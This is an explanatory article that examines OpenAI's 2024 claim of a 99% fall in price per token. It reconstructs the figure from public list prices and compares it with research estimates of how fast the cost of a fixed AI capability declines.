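# OpenAI's 2024 claim that its price per token had fallen 99% in two years

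## What did OpenAI say about falling costs in 2024?

On 1 October 2024 OpenAI said that the cost per token of using its models was 99% lower than two years before. It made the claim in the opening talk of DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco, and the main record of it is a single line in an attendee's notes. OpenAI had made a similar claim in writing that July, when it released GPT-4o mini. It compared the price of that small, cheap model with the price of text-davinci-003, a model from 2022.

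### Tokens, prices and fold declines

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI estimated in its July announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), that a million tokens fill roughly 2,500 pages of a standard book, or about 400 tokens per page. When developers build an OpenAI model into their own software, the software sends text to OpenAI's API (application programming interface). OpenAI runs the model on its computers, returns the answer with a count of the tokens that went in and came out, and bills for that count.

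How much OpenAI bills per token depends on the model. Kin Lane (2026) writes in *OpenAI API Pricing* that people who ask what the API costs usually want one number, and that there isn't one. Each model has at least two list prices per million tokens, one for input tokens, which the developer sends, and one for output tokens, which the model generates. The prices differ because output ties up the hardware for longer. A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. In the price table of OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), dated the day of the conference, an output token costs four times as much as an input token for every model.

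The amount of content that one token covers also varies, so the price per token doesn't fully show what developers paid. GPT-4o mini shares a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with its larger sibling GPT-4o, and OpenAI said that this tokenizer made non-English text cheaper to handle. That saving doesn't appear in the price per token. In *GPT-4o mini*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI employee, Romain Huet, as saying that an image cost the same in dollars on both models. OpenAI kept the cost equal by having GPT-4o mini use more tokens per image, so developers saved nothing on images despite the lower price per token.

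Percentages are an awkward way to describe falls this large because a small difference in the percentage can mean a large difference in the new price. If a price falls by a fraction p, 1 − p of the old price remains, so the old price was 1/(1 − p) times the new one. This ratio is the fold decline. A fall of 90% is a 10-fold decline, 99% is 100-fold and 99.9% is 1,000-fold. Rounding also matters because falls of 98.5% and 99.4% both round to 99%, although the first is a 67-fold decline and the second a 167-fold one.

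### The July statements

GPT-4o mini went on sale on 18 July 2024. Near the end of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new model's cost per token "has dropped by 99%" compared with text-davinci-003, which it described as "a less capable model introduced in 2022". OpenAI was comparing the prices of two products, not reporting a price cut on one. "Cost" here means what the customer pays, since the company did not disclose what it spends on serving a token. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a social media post around the launch that the older model had cost 100 times more, which is equivalent to a 99% drop.

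The two models came from opposite ends of OpenAI's range. text-davinci-003 was the strongest general text model the company sold when it was released at the end of November 2022, days before ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini was the small model of its generation and replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT. Willison calculated that when GPT-4o mini launched, GPT-4o cost 33 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token.

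GPT-4o mini was small but not weak by the standards of 2022. OpenAI reported that it scored 82.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge then commonly used to compare language models. Google's Gemini Flash scored 77.9% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 73.8%, and GPT-4o mini cost less than either. The announcement called text-davinci-003 "less capable" but gave no MMLU score for it. The claim is hardly in doubt, though, because GPT-4o mini also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had followed text-davinci-003 in 2023, on academic benchmarks.

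The size of the price drop depends on which older model is used for comparison. In the same announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4o mini "more than 60% cheaper" than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a decline of a little over 2.5-fold, and "an order of magnitude" more affordable than earlier frontier models, its term for the most capable models of their time. These comparisons can all be true, but a developer who had already moved to GPT-3.5 Turbo had received most of the 99% saving before July 2024 and would have seen only the 60% reduction on the next bill.

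### The October statements

The DevDay claim is much less well documented. Willison posted live notes from the audience, and at 10:43 Willison (2024), in *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog*, wrote that price drops were the next topic and added, "Cost-per-token is already 99% cheaper than two years ago." The entry doesn't include the speaker's name or the models being compared. The next day Willison (2024), in *OpenAI DevDay*, explained that his live notes are paraphrases unless he uses quotation marks, and he used none here. The speaker probably did give both numbers, 99% and two years, but the wording may well be Willison's.

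No official recording or slide has turned up to settle the matter. OpenAI ran no livestream and, as Willison noted, did not invite the media. At the start of Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), a podcast episode from the event, the presenter explains that the organisers asked attendees not to record the opening keynotes. The page that OpenAI (2025) kept up for the conference has product announcements, guides and developer stories, but no keynote video or cost figure. OpenAI's posts of 1 October about its new features don't mention the 99% figure either. Lorikeet's *New features and savings woo devs, but OpenAI isn’t the LLM victor* (2024), a summary on a software vendor's news page, is a second but weak record of the claim. It reports that API costs fell 99% over two years, again without naming a model.

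The speaker was most likely Olivier Godement, OpenAI's head of product for the platform, who led the entire keynote according to Latent Space. This is an inference, because colleagues joined him for demonstrations. Altman did not present that morning.

The October line can reasonably be read as repeating the July comparison. The percentage is the same, the two statements are less than eleven weeks apart, and GPT-4o mini was still the cheapest model in the price table that OpenAI published that day. Text-davinci-003 was 22 months old by then, which roughly fits the claim's two years. But the October line names neither the older model nor the newer one, and only the July announcement links the claim to text-davinci-003. The choice of newer model matters as much as the choice of older one. In the same price table, o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, cost exactly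 100 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, for both input and output. A 99% decline is also a factor of 100, so the "cost per token" of OpenAI's models in October 2024 could differ between models by as much as the entire claimed decline.

At a small press conference at OpenAI's headquarters to open the event, Godement gave reporters a larger figure. According to VentureBeat (2024), he said that GPT-3 had been the leading model just two years earlier and that the company had since cut costs by "almost 1000x". He added that he could not think of another technology that had become so much cheaper in two years.

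A 1,000-fold decline is a fall of 99.9%, not 99%. If Godement also gave the keynote figure, he gave two figures around the same event that differ by a factor of about ten, presumably because they had different starting points. It is not certain which costs he meant, because the reporter inserted "[those]" before "costs" to tie them to GPT-3. GPT-3 was also a family of models at several prices, so the name alone does not identify a starting price.

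### What the claim introduced at DevDay

In the keynote, OpenAI used the 99% figure to lead into its announcements of prompt caching and distillation tools. Willison recorded the caching announcement a minute after the figure, and the distillation tools a minute after that. OpenAI did not cut its list prices that morning. Willison had hoped it would, as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were in a price war, but decided that caching was the price drop, "in an interesting shape".

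Prompt caching lets a provider save the work a language model does on the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. This is possible because the model's computation for each token doesn't depend on the tokens after it. Many applications send the same text repeatedly. For example, a coding assistant sends the same files with each request, and a chatbot typically sends the whole conversation so far with each new message. From 1 October, OpenAI charged half price for these reused input tokens. The discount applied to prompts longer than 1,024 tokens and covered the longest matching opening, in steps of 128 tokens. Caches usually expired after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour.

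Developers didn't have to change their code. Godement told Latent Space that OpenAI had aimed for this from the start, so that nobody would need to learn what a prompt prefix is. Anthropic's version saved more, 90% on cached input, but Willison pointed out that it took significantly more work to set up. Google charged by the hour to store a cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already been offering an automatic discount for some months. OpenAI's discount has since grown to up to 95%, according to its current documentation, and caching is still on by default.

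A sample usage record in OpenAI's caching post illustrates the discount. The request has 2,006 input tokens, 1,920 of them cached, and 300 output tokens. GPT-4o then cost $2.50 per million input tokens, $1.25 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the request would have cost 0.56 cents with caching and 0.80 without. That is a saving of 30%, even though nearly all the input was cached, because output was still charged at full price. Caching could at most halve the bill, and only if almost the whole prompt was cached and the answer was very short. That would be useful to a company with a large bill, but it is far smaller than the 100-fold decline mentioned just before in the same talk.

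Distillation could save developers more, but it took work. It means training a small model on a large model's outputs until the small model does a particular job about as well. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) describes the procedure. The developer first writes an evaluation, which tests how well a model does the job, and then stores the answers a large model such as GPT-4o gives to real requests. The developer trains GPT-4o mini further on the answers worth copying, runs the evaluation again and, if the result is poor, adjusts the examples and repeats. Developers could already do all this by hand. OpenAI's new tools stored the answers and ran the evaluations on its own platform, and Willison thought the package was more a usability improvement, with some rebranding, than a new capability.

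At an afternoon session on distillation, OpenAI staff used an email application's suggested replies as their example. One of Latent Space's hosts had the impression that the small model had lost only about 2% in performance. The staff recommended distillation for narrow tasks, with thousands of examples rather than millions, and advised against it for broad tasks that also demand high precision.

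OpenAI also said, according to Willison's notes, that GPT-4o cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o mini. The ratio was closer to 17 at that day's list prices. A developer who distilled GPT-4o into GPT-4o mini would have saved less, because OpenAI charged twice as much per token for a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini as for the standard one. The distilled model therefore cost about an eighth as much to run as GPT-4o, not counting the cost of training it.

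## Which prices give a fall of 99%?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the calculation behind its 99% figure, but the figure is easy to reproduce from the public list prices of the two models in the July comparison.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its running list of retired models, gives the older price as $20 per million tokens for text-davinci-003, for both input and output. GPT-4o mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the size of the fall depends on the mix of input and output tokens a developer uses. It is common to compare models by a blended price, an average that assumes three input tokens for every output token. For GPT-4o mini, the blended price is (3 × $0.15 + $0.60) / 4, or $0.2625 per million tokens.

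| Newer model and type of price | Price per million tokens | Change from text-davinci-003 ($20) | Fold decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, input | $0.15 | −99.25% | 133 |
| GPT-4o mini, output | $0.60 | −97% | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini, blended | $0.2625 | −98.7% | 76 |
| GPT-4o mini, cached input | $0.075 | −99.6% | 267 |
| GPT-4o from August 2024, blended | $4.375 | −78% | 4.6 |
| o1-preview, blended | $26.25 | +31% | none |

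The price fall from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4o mini is exactly 99% when there are eight input tokens for every output token. If x is the share of input tokens in the total, the average price on GPT-4o mini is 0.15x + 0.60(1 − x), or 0.60 − 0.45x, in dollars per million tokens. A 99% fall from $20 leaves $0.20, so x must be 8/9. This mix is plausible, since many applications process far more text than they generate. The sample request in OpenAI's caching post, with nearly seven input tokens per output token, would have cost 99.0% less on GPT-4o mini than on text-davinci-003, even without caching.

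After rounding, the price fell by 99% for requests with at least two input tokens per output token, and so did the blended price. Costs fell less for developers who mainly generated text. For a 100-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the bill fell by 97.2%, which leaves almost three times as much to pay as a 99% fall would.

With the cached input price that OpenAI introduced at DevDay, the fall is 99.6%. That rounds to 100%, so the speaker who gave the 99% figure that morning probably wasn't counting the cached price.

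It matters little which older model the speaker had in mind, because by October 2022 text-davinci-002 and the original Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, also cost $20 per million tokens. OpenAI had cut Davinci's price from $60 on 1 September, according to *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), a post to developers on the company's forum.

### Leading models and small models

The choice of the newer model matters far more. In August 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, halving the input price to $2.50 and cutting the output price by a third to $10, according to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). Even then, GPT-4o's blended price was only 78% below text-davinci-003's price, and its output price was only 50% below. O1-preview cost $15 for input and $60 for output, so its blended price was 31% higher than text-davinci-003's price and its output price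 was three times as high.

A developer who always used OpenAI's best model therefore saw far less than a 100-fold decline. That was still true in 2026, when OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens for input and $50 for output, a blended price of $20, the same as text-davinci-003's. Comparing small models also gives a modest fall. Text-ada-001, the cheapest GPT-3 model on OpenAI's list, cost $0.40 per million tokens. GPT-4o mini's blended price was 34% lower, but its output price was 50% higher.

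It is still fair to compare the leading model of 2022 with the small model of 2024, because the small one was also more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, gives an MMLU score of 64.8% for a model it calls GPT-3.5, dated 30 November 2022. This is probably text-davinci-003, given the date and the $20 price. GPT-4o mini scored 82.0%. A developer satisfied with text-davinci-003 could switch to GPT-4o mini, which did better on this test, and pay roughly a hundredth as much.

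### Most of the saving came in the first three months

OpenAI's main list prices from 2022 to 2024 are below. Until late 2023 the company quoted prices per thousand tokens, so the early figures are multiplied by 1,000 to give prices per million. GPT-4's prices come from *GPT‑4*, OpenAI's launch announcement of March 2023, and the November 2023 prices come from its announcement at its first DevDay.

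| Date | Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until August 2022 | Davinci (GPT-3) | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $1 | $2 | $1.25 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $15 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
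| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.2625 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | $4.375 |

Text-davinci-003 was the obvious choice for only about three months. OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a news report from the time. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published at the start of March 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, a 90% cut. OpenAI added that early testers had switched from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts.

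After that, the prices of OpenAI's cheapest models fell more slowly. Epoch AI lists a blended price of $0.75 per million tokens for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini's blended price is $0.2625, which is 65% lower and agrees with OpenAI's figure of "more than 60%". The price fell 10-fold in the cut from $20 to $2, then a further 7.6-fold over the next 16 months. The first cut accounts for $18 of the $19.74 that a developer eventually saved on each million tokens.

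### The claims of 1,000-fold and 150-fold falls

Two OpenAI executives have given larger figures than 99%. The calculations below are reconstructed from list prices, since neither executive is known to have published his own.

Olivier Godement's figure of "almost 1000x", which VentureBeat reported from the DevDay press conference, is hard to reach. From Davinci's $20 price, even the cached input price of GPT-4o mini gives only a 267-fold decline. From Davinci's older price of $60, the decline is 229-fold to the blended price, 400-fold to the ordinary input price and 800-fold to the cached input price. "Almost 1000x" could describe the 800-fold decline, but that compares a price OpenAI had stopped charging 25 months earlier with a discounted price introduced the day he spoke.

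The prices of fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, also give an 800-fold fall. The September 2022 price cut did not apply to these models, so a fine-tuned Davinci still cost $120 per million tokens (OpenAI listed this as the price per thousand, evidently a misprint). A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million tokens for cached input.

The ratio exceeds 1,000 only if the comparison starts from GPT-3's first commercial prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* reported that from October 2020 developers on the $100-a-month plan would pay 8 cents for each extra thousand tokens, or $80 per million. That is 1,067 times the cached price of GPT-4o mini, but over four years instead of two. Godement may have meant OpenAI's own serving costs, in which case list prices can't confirm or refute the claim.

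In a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, which Willison (2025) quoted, Sam Altman wrote that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. This is wrong for GPT-4o at list prices. At launch, GPT-4o was 6 times cheaper than GPT-4 on input and 4 times cheaper on output. After the August price cut, it was 12 and 6 times cheaper. In *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, Andrew Ng (2024) assumed four input tokens for every output token and calculated that the price had fallen from $36 to $4 per million tokens, a 9-fold decline in 17 months. A comparison more favourable to Altman's claim would set the $60 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for a version of GPT-4 for longer texts against GPT-4o's later cached price of $1.25, but that still gives only a 48-fold drop.

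GPT-4o mini's prices fit Altman's 150-fold figure much better. The model was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 on input and 100 times cheaper on output, and its blended price was 143 times lower. The midpoint of the input and output ratios is 150. Altman most likely had GPT-4o mini's price in mind but said GPT-4o.

That substitution matters for Altman's argument because he used the figure in his essay as an example of the falling cost of "a given level of AI". Whether GPT-4o mini was at GPT-4's level depends on the test. It scored lower on MMLU than the original GPT-4 (86.0%, according to Epoch AI). But OpenAI said at launch that it ranked above GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which compares chatbots by users' votes.

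### What a list price leaves out

A list price can change by more or less than the provider's costs, because the provider's margin can also change. For example, if OpenAI kept 80% of text-davinci-003's price as gross margin, that price was five times the cost of serving a token. If it then sold GPT-4o mini at cost, the price could fall 100-fold with only a 20-fold fall in the cost of serving. The true margins are unknown, so the 99% figure can't be converted into a gain in efficiency.

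OpenAI has tied some of its price cuts to lower costs. Angela credited the September 2022 cut to models that had become more efficient to run. The best evidence is for March 2023, when OpenAI said that it had reduced the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December and was passing the savings on. The price cut that came with GPT-3.5 Turbo was also exactly 90%. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the largest single cut in the 99% fall probably reflected lower running costs.

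Other prices look more like commercial decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices and quadruples output tokens* describes the August 2024 cut as a likely response to competition. In 2026 OpenAI described the price of GPT-5.6 Sol as "promotional pricing" that would last until 30 November. Some customers also pay less than the standard price. Ng pointed out that OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-4o through its Batch API, which can take up to 24 hours to return answers.

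The price per token also leaves out developers' savings from the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which splits many texts into fewer tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o*, a short greeting needed 4.4 times fewer tokens in Gujarati (33 instead of 145), 3.5 times fewer in Telugu and 3.3 times fewer in Tamil. English and five other European languages needed only 1.1 to 1.3 times fewer, according to *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

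These differences in token counts multiply with the price cuts. From GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the input price per token fell 12-fold, but the cost of sending the Gujarati greeting fell 53-fold and the cost of sending an English text fell about 13- to 16-fold. These comparisons can't correct the 99% figure exactly, because they start from GPT-4's tokenizer and text-davinci-003 used an older one. But they suggest that the fall in price per token understates the savings for many users of languages other than English.

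The gains were uneven, though. Microsoft compared the two tokenizers on Indian languages and found that the average count for its Malayalam texts fell from 4,775 tokens to 957. The count fell by about 38% for Kashmiri and did not improve for Manipuri. Languages with large gains had also been expensive to begin with. In an October 2024 World Bank paper, Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues found that tokenization still made OpenAI's API more expensive for speakers of languages in low-income and lower-middle-income countries than for English speakers.

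## Does the price of a fixed capability fall as fast?

The lowest market price for the level of capability in OpenAI's comparison fell even faster than OpenAI's own price. By October 2024, a developer could match text-davinci-003's MMLU score for about 1/286 of its price, while GPT-4o mini's blended price was 1/76 of text-davinci-003's. For other benchmarks and later years, researchers have published estimates of price declines ranging from under 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they hold fixed and which price they count.

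### How to price a capability

To price a capability instead of a product, researchers pick a benchmark and a target score, find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and measure how fast that lowest price falls. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls a closely related measure "expenditure at fixed score", the least one has to spend for a model to reach the target. Each series starts with the first model to reach the score, because the score has no price before then.

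Annual rates make the results comparable across periods of different lengths. A price that falls F-fold in T years falls F^(1/T)-fold a year. OpenAI's 99% (100-fold) fall in two years is therefore 10-fold a year. The two models in the July comparison came out less than 20 months apart, so the 76-fold fall in the blended price is about 14-fold a year.

### The first estimates

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz six weeks after DevDay, estimates how fast the price of a fixed MMLU score has fallen. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that scored at least 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model at that level was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which Together.ai sold for $0.06, a 1,000-fold decline, or 10-fold a year. At a score of 83, the price had fallen about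 62-fold since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 12-fold a year.

a16z invests in AI companies and has an interest in good news about their costs, but the prices were public. Appenzeller took them from archived web pages and used the simple average of the input and output prices. This rule gives output more weight than the usual blend of three to one. It puts GPT-4o mini at $0.375 instead of $0.2625, and would shrink OpenAI's 76-fold decline to 53-fold.

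Appenzeller called the method "far from perfect". Developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make cheap models look better than they are. Some scores came from tests that first showed the model several worked examples. The search covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models, so it could have missed a cheaper model.

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a broader study, with six benchmarks covering general knowledge, PhD-level science, mathematics (two tests), coding and users' votes between chatbots. Whenever a model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, the researchers kept every model that reached it at a lower blended price than any earlier model had. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time. If the natural logarithm falls by b a year, the price falls by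 a factor of e^b a year.

The rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from January 2024 onward raised the median to 200-fold.

The slowest and fastest trends in Epoch AI's price table need careful interpretation. The slowest start with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, so they leave out OpenAI's earlier 90% cut. The fastest tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It is based on four models released within seven months, at $7.50, $6, $2.19 and $0.12 per million tokens. The lowest price fell 63-fold in that time, and the fitted line would give a roughly 900-fold fall if it continued for a full year.

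The two studies agree fairly well on MMLU. The fitted prices in Epoch AI's table fall about 12-fold a year at GPT-3's score, compared with the 10-fold a year Appenzeller found at nearly the same level. Epoch AI's higher median comes from other benchmarks, higher scores and shorter periods.

### The closest comparison with OpenAI's claim

Epoch AI's table also includes a series of prices for models that match GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8%, which is probably the score of text-davinci-003. Each row below shows a new lowest price for a model that scored at least that high.

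| Release date in the table | Cheapest model | MMLU score | Blended price per million tokens | Fold decline since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 64.8% | $20 | 1 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | $2 | 10 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | $0.75 | 27 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | $0.50 | 40 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | $0.13 | 154 |
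| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | $0.10 | 200 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 75% | $0.07 | 286 |

The last model is dated 3 October, two days after DevDay, so the decline was about 200-fold (99.5%) on the day of the keynote and 286-fold (99.7%) by the end of that week. If read as a claim about the open-market price of this level of capability, the 99% figure understated the decline.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in quality. GPT-4o mini scored higher than any model in the table, so developers who switched to it got more than the old level of capability. Those who needed only the old level could pay less, but only by using another company's model.

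Some dates in the middle of the series look too early. OpenAI's blended price for GPT-3.5 Turbo was still $1.25 in November 2023. GPT-4o mini undercut Gemini 1.5 Flash in July 2024 at $0.26, so Gemini 1.5 Flash can't have cost $0.13 from May until then. In both cases, Epoch AI probably paired a later price with the model's release date. These dates don't affect the 286-fold decline, which is calculated from the first and last rows. The price in this series fell about 16-fold a year by the fitted line and about 22-fold a year by the two end points, both faster than OpenAI's 14-fold.

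### From price per token to cost per task

The price per token is a poor guide to the total cost when models use very different numbers of tokens, so Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study. For six of its trends, it also compared the price per token with the cost of running the whole benchmark, and found that the two had fallen about equally fast. Where they differed most, the cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token 400-fold.

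Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models and priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. Their three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. They then fitted the equation

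log C = β₀ + β₁ · logit(s) + β₂ · t

where C is the cost of a run, s the share of the benchmark that the model got right and t the time in years. The logit function, ln(s/(1 − s)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The term β₂ shows how the cost changes over time for models with equal scores, and the annual fold decline is e^(−β₂). The main estimates leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

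In the March 2026 version of the paper, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The paper summarizes this as roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. These estimates are very uncertain: the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified, which has only 13 data points, is wide enough to include no decline.

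Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The average cost of a benchmark run across all models, regardless of score, stayed flat or rose, and SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars to run on some models. These costs can rise even as tokens get cheaper. In the paper's example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

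The price per token can also understate how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about 3-fold over those eight months, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. Even so, the cost of reaching that score fell at a rate of about 5-fold a year.

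*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's newest study, which measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost per question fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall 99.4% in two years, slightly more than OpenAI claimed for its tokens. The decline was also faster than those Roodman and Bye measured for DNA sequencing, computing, lithium batteries and electricity, which lends some support to Olivier Godement's remark at DevDay that no other technology had become so much cheaper in two years.

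The decline slows as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their main example comes from the early, faster period. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with a model they call o3 (probably o3-mini, given the release date of 31 January 2025). Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold decline.

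### Prices across the whole market

The cheapest model at a given score is only one of hundreds on the market. To measure average prices, statistical agencies often use a matched-model index, which tracks each product's price from month to month. Such an index would miss OpenAI's 99% fall almost entirely, because text-davinci-003 was still listed at $20 when OpenAI retired it, and GPT-4o mini would enter the index as a new product with no earlier price to compare.

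Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, then used a regression to build a hedonic index, which tracks the price of a given capability, from January 2025 to July 2026. The index fell by about 40% a year, while matched-model indices for the same market fell by 7%. On a logarithmic scale, the usual one for such comparisons, the hedonic index fell seven times as fast (0.51 against 0.07 a year). The average listed price rose slightly, but buyers gained because new models were more capable at similar prices. Half of the hedonic index's total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

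The 40% estimate is uncertain. Other ways of handling errors in the capability estimates, and leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, give central estimates from 29% to 59% a year. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, gave a figure equivalent to 52%. Zhu lowered it after finding that the last month of data came from a different source, which had distorted the index. The revised paper also withdraws an earlier result on the price per completed task, because the token counts behind it all came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

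In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 60 price records into tiers and fitted a trend to each. For models with input prices below $0.50 per million tokens, prices halved every 1.10 years, a 1.9-fold fall each year. Middle-tier prices halved every 1.55 years. For flagships, priced above $5, time explained only 3% of the variation in price, so there was no clear trend. This flagship result is consistent with the prices of OpenAI's own best models.

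But the rates for the two lower tiers are weak evidence of how fast the price of a capability falls. Du defined the tiers by price, so a capability that falls from $20 to $0.26 moves from the top tier to the bottom one, and most of its decline appears in neither trend.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Period | Price | What stays fixed | Annual fold decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July comparison | Nov 2022 – Jul 2024 | per token | the seller | 14 |
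| Appenzeller | Nov 2021 – Nov 2024 | per token | an MMLU score of 42 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | per token | scores on six benchmarks | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | per benchmark run | scores on three benchmarks | 5 to 12 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 – 2026 | per question | scores on five benchmarks | 13 |
| Zhu | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | per token | estimated capability, averaged over all models | 1.7 |
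| Du, cheapest tier | Dec 2022 – Mar 2026 | per token | a price range | 1.9 |

The age of the capability probably explains much of the spread. Several of Epoch AI's steepest trend lines start when a model sets a record and end within a year, so they cover only the early, fast part of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar split when they grouped models by score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

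Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than the 2025 study's: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they leave out the market's first years, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first is convincing because reasoning models do use many more tokens. The third is also convincing, since a line through four prices can be very steep by chance. The second is doubtful because Epoch AI's median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped the early years. It could still be right if the decline slowed after early 2025, when the 2025 study's data end.

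Zhu's rate is low partly because the index gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people would choose on price. For 56 models with usage data, weighting by use made the decline considerably steeper. But averaging can't fully explain the low rate, because the price per token of the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels also fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Both levels were already common in January 2025, so their prices may have fallen fastest before then.

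### What drives the declines

Smaller models account for much of the fall at low levels of capability. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B, which matched its MMLU score, has about 3 billion. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the difference in size alone would cut the cost about 58-fold. If hardware also gets 30% cheaper each year, the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, the cost falls by another factor of about 3 over three years. Other changes would have to supply the remaining factor of about 6 in the full 1,000-fold decline. This rough calculation suggests that cheaper chips explain only a small part of the decline.

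According to Appenzeller, small models improved because developers trained them on far more text than researchers had once thought optimal and got better at tuning them afterwards. The remaining savings come partly from software that moves less data through a chip's memory and from quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Some large models also save computation by using a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

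To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a fixed score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves about 3-fold a year for better algorithms, including better training data and smaller models. Including proprietary models raises the AIME figure to 11.7-fold but changes the GPQA Diamond figure only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such differences to shrinking profit margins.

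Du attributes all of the decline to productivity and none to hardware. But the productivity figure is a residual, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the measured inputs, so it would also include any cut in margins.

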